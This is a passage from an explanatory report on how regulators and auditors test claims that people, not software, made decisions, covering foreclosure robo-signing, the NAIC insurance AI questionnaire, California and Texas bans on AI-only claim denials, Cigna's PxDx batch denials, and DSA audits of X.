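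This time the testimony spread, as Cox sent the transcript to an email list of consumer lawyers and it soon reached a Florida blog on foreclosure defence, according to Mother Jones (2010). The court refused Fannie Mae's request to keep the deposition from the public. It also found that Fannie Mae had submitted the affidavit in bad faith and ordered it to pay some of Bradbury's legal costs, and Maine's highest court upheld the ruling, according to Justia's summary of *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*.

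Employees of JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo also gave depositions that summer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems*. Pew Charitable Trusts (2010) reported that by October several of the biggest banks had frozen foreclosures, and bank regulators and every state attorney general had opened investigations.

### Why routine examinations had not found it

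Officials told the GAO that federal bank examiners could check whether banks followed state foreclosure law but had seldom done so. Examiners concentrated on risks to a bank's own finances, and a servicer loses little when a loan that it manages but doesn't own goes bad. Foreclosures had also been rare, at under 1% of loans from 1979 to 2006. When examiners visited servicers, they looked at loan modifications or at the income from servicing, and did not regularly check individual foreclosures.

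The examiners' handbooks would not have helped them much. They were supposed to check that a bank had foreclosure procedures and that these covered timing. The Federal Reserve's guidance suggested sampling loans to see whether the bank had started foreclosure promptly. A servicer whose signers each got through 400 documents a day would probably have done well on that test.

Other agencies and companies left the same gap. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reviewed the servicers they hired, but did not check whether foreclosures complied with state law. Servicers with no connection to a bank handled about 6% of the loans at the 25 largest servicers and had no federal bank regulator. But divided oversight explains only part of the failure, since the OCC alone was the main regulator of banks that serviced 78% of those loans.

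### What 2,800 files could show

After servicers began admitting problems in September 2010, the regulators told them to assess their own foreclosure processes, then sent in examiners, mostly in November. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Office of Thrift Supervision (since abolished) published the results the next April in *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011). The 14 servicers examined handled more than two-thirds of the market, about 36.7 million mortgages. The agencies set aside their usual confidentiality and named the servicers because they were also publishing formal orders against them.

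The examiners read about 2,800 foreclosure files, or roughly 200 per servicer. The review teams chose them from foreclosures that were under way or complete in 2010. They picked some because the borrower had complained or the home was in an area with many foreclosures, and the rest on their own judgement. This is a reasonable way to look for problems, but the sample was not random, so the results do not generalise to all foreclosures. It was also tiny compared with the roughly 608,000 foreclosures that nine of the servicers completed in 2010 alone. The agencies acknowledged that they could not reliably estimate how many foreclosures should not have gone ahead.

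Most of the files were fairly sound. The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers generally had the documents to prove they could foreclose, although examiners sometimes had to ask for more. At some servicers, the amounts on the affidavits differed from the servicer's own records. The difference was typically under $500, and in nearly half of those cases it was to the borrower's disadvantage. Examiners also found a small number of foreclosures that should have stopped, for example because the borrower was on active military service or had just filed for bankruptcy.

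As with the insurer's denials, no one could tell from the files whether the signers had read what they signed. If the law firm had copied the figures correctly, an affidavit that Stephan signed without reading would have shown no errors.

The agencies stated that they based their findings about the signing primarily on interviews with staff and on the servicers' self-assessments. They concluded that signers often had not checked the documents or did not have the knowledge they swore they had. Notaries had certified signatures they had not witnessed, and some documents referred to an oath nobody had administered. The agencies judged the process for signing and notarising affidavits inadequate at most of the 14 servicers.

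A firm's self-assessment is weak evidence that all is well. In testimony to the House Financial Services Committee in July 2011, the Federal Reserve criticised servicers' self-assessments for missing specific weaknesses. A self-assessment is more credible when the firm admits something damaging, as here, and the interviews supported what the firms admitted.

Inspectors can check what staff say in interviews against workload figures. The servicers each handled between 100 and more than 25,000 foreclosure actions a month. If a servicer with 25,000 actions needed one affidavit for each, and a proper check took five minutes, the checks would take about 2,080 hours a month, or 13 people working full time. The agencies commonly found too few staff assigned to review, sign and notarise affidavits, though they did not publish the number of documents per signer. According to the GAO, one servicer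 increased its document-signing staff from 5 to 80 as it corrected its procedures. Such figures can show that signers had too little time overall, but not which affidavits they signed without checking.

Examiners could have used notary records to narrow this down, because the signer does not keep them. Stephan had no log of what he signed, but about six notaries in his department logged what they notarised. An examiner could use these logs to count a signer's documents for a given day, then ask the notaries whether the signer had been in the room. But the agencies attributed their findings about notaries to interviews and self-assessments, and did not mention using logs.

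Poor records made other tests harder too. At most servicers, examiners could not clearly trace the amounts on an affidavit back to the servicer's system. Outside law firms often held the foreclosure documents, so examiners had to assemble files from several places while on site.

FlaglerLive reported that servicers maintained their records were largely accurate and the affidavits were errors of form, not substance. The 2,800 files partly support that defence, but examiners had not analysed each loan's full payment history, so they could have missed fees or misapplied payments that pushed a borrower into default. Two servicers also preliminarily identified almost 50 foreclosures on military personnel whom federal law protected. Regulatory staff told the GAO that better controls might have prevented some of these. One such control would have been a signer who had to confirm the borrower's military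 status and did.

### The Independent Foreclosure Review

Because the sample was so small, the agencies ordered each of the 14 servicers to hire an outside firm to review foreclosures from 2009 and 2010, find borrowers who had been financially harmed and compensate them. The servicers proposed and paid the consultants. Experiments on auditors have linked this arrangement to more lenient findings. The regulators vetted the consultants' independence and approved their terms of work, and in May 2012 the OCC dismissed one of them over concerns about its independence.

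The review began in November 2011, according to the OCC. The GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) reports that about 4.3 million borrowers were eligible to request a review. Borrowers submitted more than 500,000 requests after regulators extended the deadline three times. Consultants also drew their own samples, and by December 2012 they had more than 800,000 loans to examine. One file could run to more than 2,000 pages and take up to 50 hours to review. Not every loan needed a full review, but at an average of ten hours each, 800,000 loans would have taken 4,000 people a year.

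Consultants turned the legal requirements into lists of mostly yes-or-no questions, about 2,600 at one firm and 16,000 at another. They also sampled differently because the regulators' guidance left key choices open, such as what error rate to expect. The GAO concluded that regulators could not properly judge how much harm the reviews were finding, or whether borrowers in the same position would get the same result from different consultants.

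The regulators defended this variety. They argued that a single procedure for all 14 servicers was not feasible because the servicers' computer systems recorded loans differently and their borrowers were in states with different laws. To keep the work consistent, the regulators had issued 29 joint pieces of guidance and held weekly calls with the consultants. They also released more information than they usually do about such orders, as the GAO acknowledged.

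American Banker reported in 2011 that banks had worried from the start that the cost of the review would be open-ended. Press accounts later put the consultants' fees at about $2 billion. In January 2013, about 14 months after the review began, the OCC and the Federal Reserve ended it for 11 of the 14 servicers. Their staff cited the delay in paying borrowers, the cost of the reviews and the total that borrowers could expect to receive.

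Servicers agreed to make payments instead, and more of them joined later. The final terms were $3.9 billion in cash for about 4.4 million borrowers, an average of about $890 each, plus $6 billion in help to avoid foreclosure, according to the GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014). The GAO tested the regulators' main assumptions and found that the cash sum "generally fell within a reasonable range", according to Orrick's *GAO Recommends Enhanced Oversight Of Independent Foreclosure Review Settlements* (2014). It was more critical of the $6 billion, because the regulators had set no specific objectives for it and had not analysed the available data on how much help servicers were already giving.

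Even if the consultants had finished, they might not have measured robo-signing. They were looking for financial injury, and a borrower who owed exactly what an unread affidavit stated might have suffered none. The payment plan no longer assessed individual harm. Servicers sorted borrowers into categories by loan characteristics, so two borrowers with identical loan histories would get the same payment even if a signer had read only one of their affidavits.

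## Insurance examiners and bans on AI-only denials

US state insurance departments question companies more directly than bank regulators do about how much of their decision-making is automated. In 2026, twelve departments piloted a questionnaire on how many AI models an insurer uses in each part of its business, and on whether the riskiest ones make decisions alone or advise a person. California and Texas have also banned software from denying certain health claims, so their inspectors can enforce a limit as well as check what companies report.

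### How states examine insurers

States do most of the insurance regulation in the United States, and their insurance departments can demand an insurer's records and question its staff. In a financial examination, they check whether the company will be able to pay its claims. The company's home state leads this examination, normally at least once every five years. In a market-conduct examination, they check how the company treats its customers. Any state where the company sells policies can open one, often after a run of complaints. Examiners typically read a sample of claim files and calculate an error rate. The NAIC's handbook for these examinations has long used 7% as the benchmark for claims. Below that rate, examiners usually treat the errors as slips rather than the company's general practice.

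Departments can use these existing powers to ask about AI. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance told insurers that its examiners may request information including inventories of the models behind consumer decisions, the limits the insurer has set on automation, and any AI system that the insurer's written AI program leaves out. Asking about omitted systems is sensible, but the insurer still supplies the answer. Wisconsin also suggests that insurers' contracts with AI vendors include audit rights and a duty to cooperate with regulators. Roughly half the states have adopted the NAIC's model bulletin on AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

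### The pilot questionnaire

The NAIC's questionnaire, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, was called the "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" until the working group in charge renamed it to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. It creates no new law and does not rate companies. The twelve states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, began using it in March 2026. Some added it to an examination they had already planned, and others sent it on its own. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* warned insurers that even a stand-alone request could influence what examiners look at later.

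NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) contains version 5.0, which the group released at the end of August after several months of the pilot. That version has four parts, Exhibits A to D, and examiners can choose which to send.

In Exhibit A, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses in each of thirteen business areas, including underwriting, claims, fraud, and the review of whether treatment is medically necessary, and how many it added recently. It also counts the models with "direct consumer impact", which include any that automate or augment decisions about consumers, and separates generative or agentic AI from older statistical methods.

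These counts reveal little about how much decision-making the insurer has delegated. Suppose a health insurer has one model that denies 200,000 claims a year unaided and another that recommends answers on 500 transplant requests. Exhibit A would show two models with direct consumer impact, the same number as if both only made recommendations. Examiners can also ask for an inventory of the insurer's models that gives each one's purpose, risk level and effect on consumers, but the requested fields do not include whether the model acts alone or how many decisions it makes.

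Exhibit B covers how the insurer governs its AI and comes as either a checklist or a set of questions for written answers. The written version has the most useful question for an inspector of automation, which requires the insurer to explain, for systems that directly affect consumers, whether a person is in the loop, whether volumes are high, how it finds and fixes errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluations*, a draft from before the pilot, asked only about AI uses that affect consumers, without these details.

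The answers are more useful in combination. If an insurer's software recommends 200,000 denials a year and the insurer has cut its reviewers from 40 to 10, each working 1,800 hours a year, the time available per denial has fallen from about 22 minutes to about five. Five minutes may be enough for a simple claim, but an examiner now has a reason to watch a reviewer work and to ask what reviewers used to do with the other 17 minutes. The checklist in version 5.0 has no equivalent question. Insurers fill it in with the document and page that cover matters such as staff training, vendors and consumer complaints, so an examiner who sends only the checklist could finish without asking whether anyone reviews the software's decisions.

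In Exhibit C, insurers give details of each high-risk model, including who built it, its limitations, when they last tested it and whether any regulator has acted against them over it. One of the fifteen fields is "AI model type (automate, augment, support)", which is the closest the questionnaire comes to covering how automated a decision is. The field records one label per model, not a count of decisions, so it fits badly when software handles cases in different ways, as the car lender's does.

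The insurer lists in Exhibit D the data its models use, from aerial photographs to medical records, and the source of each. An examiner can use the list to check an account of how the company makes decisions. If a model that proposes denials uses no medical records, only the reviewer could have considered the patient's history, and the examiner can check whether the reviewer opened those records.

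### What the company decides for itself

The automation label appears only in Exhibit C, and the insurer sets the risk criteria that decide which models go there. If it rates its claims software as moderate risk, it may never have to label it. A company could therefore hide an automated process by giving it a low risk rating, without lying about the label.

Version 5.0 closes part of this gap. Regulators ask for "inherent" risk, meaning the risk before the insurer's safeguards. On a strict reading, a doctor's signature on every denial counts as a safeguard, so an insurer cannot use it to justify a lower rating for a model that denies claims. Regulators can also ask for the whole inventory and question ratings that look too low, though they would need to know enough about each model to recognize them.

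The insurer may also choose the materiality threshold, the dollar amount below which something is too small to change an examiner's view of the company's finances. Regulators can set the threshold or accept the insurer's figure with an explanation. The threshold comes from financial examinations and is a poor test of consumer harm. An insurer that pays $20 billion in claims a year could wrongly deny 100,000 claims of $80 each and save $8 million, or 0.04% of the total. Few financial examiners would consider that sum material. The questionnaire counts consumer impact separately from financial impact, which helps, but in version 5.0 a single threshold could still guide all the insurer's answers in the exhibit.

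### "A human is in the loop"

On 13 August 2026 the working group heard from Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates the financial strength of insurers. According to the NAIC's published minutes, he said the most consistent answer he gets to questions about AI governance is that a human is in the loop. Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked whether insurers were putting this in writing. Imsirovic replied that most of it came in conversation and that he had not seen much documentation.

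AM Best has no formal process for collecting this information, so insurers may have written procedures that Imsirovic never saw. But insurers depend on AM Best's ratings to sell policies, and many apparently still give it only a spoken assurance, which would not satisfy a listed company's auditor.

Imsirovic also suggested that a better answer would include a case in which a person challenged the software's result, changed it or stopped the process. An examiner can then read the file behind that case and ask the reviewer about it. He added that two companies with the same policy can be run very differently, and that a company can unintentionally lose track of a tool when a trial works, more people start using the tool, and the company notices only later that the surrounding process hasn't kept up. An insurer's "support" label in Exhibit C might have been correct at the time of the trial and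 wrong a year later.

The working group addressed some of this in its final draft, version 7.0. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes new guidance on human review. Under that guidance, regulators should consider whether reviewers can reverse decisions and sometimes do, whether they have the experience to judge the software, and whether the insurer can show that the review works, for instance through override rates. Regulators should also ask for documents that corroborate what managers tell them. The working group did not adopt the formal evidence rules that several commenters proposed, and left examiners to rely on the existing examination handbooks for when an interview is enough. How rigorously examiners test claims of human review will therefore vary by state.

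Other changes narrowed the questionnaire after more than 20 comment letters, many from insurance trade associations. Exhibit D now covers only high-risk models, and Exhibit A no longer has a threshold field, although the general guidance still covers materiality. Regulators may also leave out some or all predictive models, including rule-based systems and fixed formulas, on the ground that they already see such models in insurers' rate filings. That reasoning works for pricing, but rate filings don't include the rules insurers use to deny claims. A regulator who applied the exclusion broadly could miss a simple program that rejects thousands of claims a day. Exhibit B still includes a question about how insurers discover staff using AI without permission, one of the few in the document aimed at systems missing from the inventory.

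The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting in Texas on 14–17 November 2026. Legal 500's account, dated the day after the meeting ended, still describes the adoption as a plan. Adoption would not require any state to use the exhibits, and the pilot states were already using earlier drafts under their own examination powers.

The pilot has produced new drafts but no public findings about insurers, whose answers are confidential under state law. The states surveyed the participating companies about their experience of the pilot, and Florida's representative called the process effective because the states had worked together closely. This feedback is about the questionnaire and doesn't show whether examiners found any of the answers to be false.

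### Two laws with a limit of zero

Health insurers check whether treatment is medically necessary in a process called utilization review, which may happen before, during or after the treatment. California and Texas have restricted what software may decide in this process.

Under California's SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, an AI system, algorithm or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based in whole or in part on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. AGORA's *California SB 1120*, a summary in a database of AI laws, describes this as a ban on AI replacing providers' decisions or denying care as medically unnecessary.

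Texas's SB 815 applies to utilization review agents, the companies or departments that carry out these reviews. The final text published by the Texas Legislature bars them from using an automated decision system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", which is a finding that care is not medically necessary or is experimental. An earlier version in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* would also have barred software from suggesting or recommending a denial, or assisting in one. It would have ruled out automated and augmented denials, and probably supported ones too. The enacted text clearly rules out automated denials, but it is less clear whether software "partly" makes a decision when a doctor accepts its recommendation. Legislators dropped the words that would have settled the question, which suggests that they meant to allow recommendations.

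| | California, SB 1120 | Texas, SB 815 |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | AI, algorithms and other software tools | Algorithms that use data-based analytics to make, suggest or recommend decisions |
| What software may not do | Deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | Make an adverse determination, wholly or partly |
| What the new text requires of the reviewer | Consider the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | No separate instruction in the new section |
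| Inspection | The tool must be open to inspection for audits and compliance reviews | The commissioner may audit and inspect the use of the system at any time |

Both laws let insurers approve care by machine. An insurer could automate 95% of its decisions and comply, as long as all the automated ones were approvals. According to the California State Assembly's *SB 1120*, a committee analysis of the bill before it passed, an earlier version would have had a physician supervise AI-based approvals as well. The Texas law lacks California's ban on delays, so software that keeps asking a Texas provider for more documents may never make an adverse determination. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* notes that the law expressly allows some uses of software, including administrative support and fraud detection.

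California requires that the tool be open to inspection, and an inspector who examined only the tool would see its rules and code. Texas lets its commissioner inspect how a review agent uses the system, which should cover the records of who signed each denial and when. California's regulators can get those records through their general examination powers. Texas's clause also applies directly to outside companies that review claims for insurers, so the state does not have to rely on the insurer's contract with them.

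Neither law has yet led to a widely reported penalty, though a wilful violation of California's health plan act is a crime, according to the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024). The California Department of Insurance, which oversees a separate group of health insurers, set out the new requirements in its guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025). In November 2026, the department was still asking insurers how they use AI, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

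A ban on AI-only denials sets a limit of zero, which is hard to verify by sampling. Suppose an insurer issues 300,000 medical-necessity denials a year and software alone makes 300 of them, or one in every thousand. A random sample of 100 files would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of the 300. To have a 95% chance of catching one, an examiner would need to sample about 3,000 files, and would also need some way of recognising an AI-only denial. The 7% benchmark doesn't help enforce a limit of zero, since an insurer with seven unreviewed denials in a sample of 100 would only just reach it.

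### Cigna's batch denials

A ban on AI-only denials has to deal with systems like PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which the health insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong described it in the March 2023 ProPublica article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Software compared the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pairing was acceptable under Cigna's list, the software approved the claim for payment. If not, the claim went into a batch of proposed denials for one of the company's doctors to sign.

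The doctors did not need to open the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit", and said that 50 claims took about ten seconds. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months.

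These figures are stronger evidence than Jeffrey Stephan's estimate of how long he spent on each affidavit, because they came from the company's own records. Reporters obtained the documents and spoke to former employees. State examiners had the power to demand the same records while Cigna used the system, but they would have needed to know about PxDx or ask how long reviewers spent on each denial. Complaints might not have led them to it. ProPublica reported that Cigna once estimated that only about 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, and many of the bills were small.

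Cigna rejected the report's account. It said these claims needed no individual review because PxDx only checked whether common, low-cost procedures had the right codes under public coverage policies. It also said that the check came after treatment, so it denied nobody care, and that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI. The argument against individual review has some merit. If a policy covers a vitamin test only for certain conditions and the claim lists none of them, a doctor who reads the file may have nothing to add. But a patient can have a good medical reason that the codes don't show, and only someone who opened the file would find it.

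Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They argued, among other things, that their plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that a doctor who signs a batch of denials has not made one. In 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to proceed. The plaintiffs did not need a law about AI to bring this claim. California already allowed only licensed professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary, and Cigna complied on paper because a doctor had signed each denial.

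### How the new rules would apply to PxDx

SB 1120 addresses two of Cigna's points. It covers algorithms and other software, so it would not matter whether PxDx counts as AI. It also appears to cover reviews of care the patient has already received, according to *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds has not considered 50 medical histories, so a medical-necessity denial made that way would break the law even if the signature were genuine.

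The Texas law is less clear about whether it covers this software and whether a doctor's signature is enough. Cigna could argue that matching codes against a list is not "data-based analytics", and that the doctor made the determination while the software only proposed it. An inspector would reply that the software chose which claims to deny and the doctor changed nothing, so the software made the decision at least partly. Cigna's case would be stronger if records showed that the doctors sometimes took claims out of a batch than if they showed that the doctors never did.

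An insurer might avoid both laws, which cover findings about medical necessity, by changing the reason for the denial. If the insurer rejects a claim because the codes do not match, and tells the provider to correct and resubmit the claim, it can say, sometimes truthfully, that it made a billing decision rather than a medical one. Like the payment cuts that the insurer in the first section filed as "adjustments", these claims would be missing from any sample of medical-necessity denials.

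The NAIC questionnaire could also miss a system like this. A regulator could exclude PxDx as a rule-based system, or the insurer could rate it as low risk because the sums are small. The insurer could also truthfully say that a person is in the loop, since a doctor signs every denial. The question about high volumes would be more awkward for the insurer, and the override rates suggested in version 7.0 would be even more so. An examiner could have seen the problem at Cigna from just the number of denials per doctor per month and the hours those doctors spent on them.

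State inspectors would still oversee claims for only some patients. Most Americans with health coverage through a large employer are in plans that the employer funds itself, often with an insurer such as Cigna handling the claims. Federal law generally keeps states from regulating those plans as insurance. A doctor could sign a batch of claims from both self-funded and state-regulated plans, and California's ban on AI-only denials would apply only to the state-regulated ones.

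## Independent audits under the Digital Services Act

Insurers answer regulators' questions about AI in confidence, but online platforms in the European Union must give some of their answers in public. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons disclosing any use of automation in the decision. The largest platforms must also publish regular reports on their automated moderation and hire an outside firm every year to audit their compliance with the Act.

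The audits cover platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Wikipedia. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these companies and can fine them. The first audit reports came out in late 2024. They let outsiders see which tests an auditor ran on a company's claims about automation, whereas US bank and insurance examinations are usually confidential.

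### The clauses on automation

| Clause | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Article 15(1)(e) | Publish reports on its automated moderation, including its purposes, accuracy, possible error rate and safeguards |
| Article 16(6) | Handle reports of illegal content diligently and objectively, and tell the person who sent the report if it used automated means |
| Article 17(3)(c) | Tell a user whose content it restricts whether automated means found the content or played a part in the decision |
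| Article 20(6) | Have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints, and not leave those decisions solely to automated means |

Articles 15, 16 and 17 require platforms to disclose automation but do not limit it, so software may make every initial decision. Under Article 20(6), however, software alone may not decide a complaint. This resembles California's ban on AI-only denials but is looser, because staff must supervise the decisions but the clause does not explicitly require a person to consider each one.

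Suppose software removes a Polish user's advertisement for a handbag as counterfeit, and the user complains. To verify the platform's disclosures, an auditor would compare the statement of reasons with the removal log to see whether the statement's entry on automation was true. The auditor would also look for evidence that somebody who could read Polish had opened the complaint. To check the published error rate, the auditor would have to reassess a sample of past removals.

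Even a perfect check of these notices would miss some automated decisions, because platforms don't have to send a statement of reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is essentially spam. Platforms have more reason to rely on software for spam than for almost anything else.

### How an audit works

Under Article 37, the platform chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The consultants in the US foreclosure review worked under a similar arrangement, except that regulators vetted them before they started.

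The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer its questions and refrain from influencing the outcome. But if the platform refuses to answer, the auditor cannot compel it to. The auditor can record a negative conclusion or decline to reach one, and leave any further action to the Commission.

The Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets the detailed rules. Auditors must work to reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, and they must justify their methods and sample sizes. Before testing, they assess three risks for each obligation. Inherent risk is the risk that the platform breaks the rule, given the nature of its service and of the rule. Control risk is the risk that the platform's own checks fail to catch this, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses it too. Auditing textbooks multiply them:

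audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor wants no more than a 5% chance of passing a platform that is breaking a rule. If inherent risk is 80% and control risk is 50%, detection risk can be at most 12.5%, which calls for extensive testing. If inherent risk is 20% and control risk is still 50%, the auditor can accept a detection risk of 50% and test much less.

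For each obligation, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to produce an audit implementation report, which must explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify rejecting them. The platform must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit. It may black out confidential details, but the Commission and the national regulator get the full text.

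### X's first audit

X hired the consulting firm FTI for its first audit, which X published as X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). For the second it hired the accounting firm BDO. The two firms reached these conclusions on the automation clauses:

| Clause | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 15(1), transparency reports | Negative | Positive |
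| 16(6), handling of reports from users | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| 17(3), statements of reasons | Positive with comments | Positive |
| 20(6), complaints | Positive | Positive |

FTI used public information, internal documents, written statements, written answers to questions, and interviews. In much of this material, X's staff described what X did. FTI also ran its own tests, such as trying to find X's contact page as an ordinary user would, and read operational logs for some clauses.

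FTI faulted X's transparency reports under Article 15(1) for omitting possible error rates and safeguards for automated tools, and the grounds for users' complaints. FTI also learned that staff extracted the figures by hand for each report. FTI watched a live demonstration and was satisfied that staff reviewed the numbers, but its published account doesn't describe recalculating any.

To assess X's compliance with Article 16(6), FTI asked for the internal policies that X's reviewers apply to reported content. X refused to provide a list or samples, claiming privilege, much as GMAC's lawyer had done when Thomas Cox questioned Jeffrey Stephan. X's staff described a process that seemed to meet the rule, but FTI had nothing to test their description against and recorded no conclusion. An auditor's right of access is weak when the platform decides what is privileged, and FTI could not ask a judge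 to rule on the claim, as Cox could have done.

For statements of reasons, FTI compared X's templates with a limited number of real notices and found that they matched. It criticised only the notices about advertising revenue. This kind of test can establish that notices have a place for information on automation, but not that the information is true, because a notice can follow the template and still wrongly attribute software's decision to a person.

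FTI found that human agents decide complaints at X, with additional peer review when they overturn the original decision. An agent who wants to avoid that review therefore has some reason to let an automated decision stand.

FTI cut back its testing of one clause on reporting illegal content because time was short and X had few staff available. It also defined reasonable assurance as comfort "short of a guarantee but considered adequate given the likely benefits", a less demanding standard than the usual one.

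### X's second audit

BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. X and BDO agreed the terms on 26 March 2025, so BDO could only work from records and recollection for the first seven months.

BDO listed 75 requirements. It reached no conclusion on ten of them, including Article 16(6), because the Commission had opened proceedings against X over them. For another 14, BDO checked only the design of X's procedures, because X reported that no relevant cases had come up. It gave positive conclusions, with or without comments, on the remaining 51.

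The 14 requirements without cases include Article 23(1), under which platforms must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. X's management confirmed that no such suspension had occurred in ten months, and BDO concluded that it had nothing to sample. But BDO recorded that X suspends users who frequently break its own rules. X may therefore have filed all its suspensions as breaches of those rules, including any for illegal content, just as the insurer in the first section filed payment cuts as "adjustments". BDO could have looked for illegal content among the rule-breaking cases, but its report mentions no such test.

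BDO's test of the transparency reports consisted of one enquiry with X and ten checks of what X had published. BDO confirmed, for example, that X had published the number of notices it processed by automated means, but none of the 11 steps involved comparing that number with X's systems. In an appendix, BDO described its substantive testing as verifying the accuracy and completeness of transparency reports, so it may have done more than it listed. The steps also don't mention error rates or safeguards, which had led FTI to its negative conclusion. Under a separate clause, BDO did confirm that X had published accuracy indicators for each official EU language. X may have fixed its reports between the two audits, but BDO's account doesn't show how much this explains the change from a negative to a positive conclusion.

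BDO looked at at least one notice that X had sent to a user and confirmed that it covered the use of automated means. It also found that X's software automatically chooses the template and fills it in from the moderation system. The statement about automation is therefore only as accurate as the record it comes from, and BDO did not describe tracing any such statement back to its record. BDO came closest to checking code for these clauses when it inspected the scheduled program that sends X's statements of reasons to the Commission's public database every hour. It established that the program ran on time and excluded personal data.

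Article 20(6) was the only provision for which BDO tested whether people had made the decisions that X reported as human. BDO inspected items from X's complaint-handling system and found that a qualified staff member had made each decision. X blacked out the description of the items, so the public version does not show how many there were, how they were selected or what in the record indicated that a person had decided. If BDO relied on a staff name beside each decision, Cigna's batch denials would also have passed the test. The time between opening and closing each complaint would have been better evidence.

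A small sample can also miss automated decisions. If software alone decided 5% of complaints, BDO would have a 28% chance of finding no such cases in a random sample of 25. BDO applied no materiality threshold to this clause, so in principle a single such case would count as a breach.

BDO's risk ratings add to the doubt. It rated inherent risk for Article 20(6) as high, and control risk and detection risk as medium. Under the textbook formula, high inherent risk calls for low detection risk, but BDO assigned medium detection risk to every obligation with high inherent risk, and low detection risk only to obligations with low or medium inherent risk. BDO gave no reasons for individual ratings. It may have been recording how hard a breach would be to spot rather than how much testing it planned, but then the ratings do not show how it reached reasonable assurance on the riskiest clauses.

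X also set many of the standards, since the terms of the audit have the company interpret the requirements and develop the benchmarks. The Act requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", which BDO's report defines as acting in accordance with X's policies. By that definition, X could count as diligent even if its policy were to let software make every decision.

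### Clauses under investigation

BDO said it could not audit the ten clauses because it lacked the documents behind the Commission's proceedings and so could not identify all the risks. John Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* traces this approach to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong. In many cases, the group advises auditors not to give a conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is already investigating. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, so the guidance reaches most of the market.

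The auditors' argument has some merit. The Commission may hold evidence they have not seen, and an auditor who passes a platform shortly before the Commission fines it could face legal claims. Albert, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory, replies that the auditors are withdrawing where the public most needs another check. He also cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the Act permits these refusals. An auditor could avoid much of the risk by publishing its tests and their results without a conclusion, but BDO published neither for the ten clauses.

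FTI had not followed the guidance. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, and FTI still gave negative conclusions on X's assessment and reduction of systemic risks, meaning widespread harms such as the spread of illegal content. Another DSA Observatory article, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, presented FTI's work as an example of how to do better.

X responded a month after the audit with its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). According to Albert, X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the rules were uncertain and that the Commission might reach a different view. It then replaced FTI with BDO. Of the 19 companies or services that had published two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

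Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU rules require it periodically to protect independence. X's reasons for changing are not public. Still, a platform can easily get a less critical report if it can replace a critical auditor with one from a group that advises against commenting on open investigations.

In its reply to BDO's audit, X (2025) said that BDO's missing documents were outside X's control and that it had controls in place for all ten clauses under investigation. It also cited BDO's statement that, without those clauses, the overall opinion would have been "positive with comments". X's controls for Article 16(6) remain untested in public, first because X withheld its policies and then because the Commission was investigating. The Commission's 2024 proceedings against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also cover Article 16(6), so an auditor who follows the guidance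 would have grounds not to reach a conclusion on Meta's compliance with it either.

### Other platforms and the overall results

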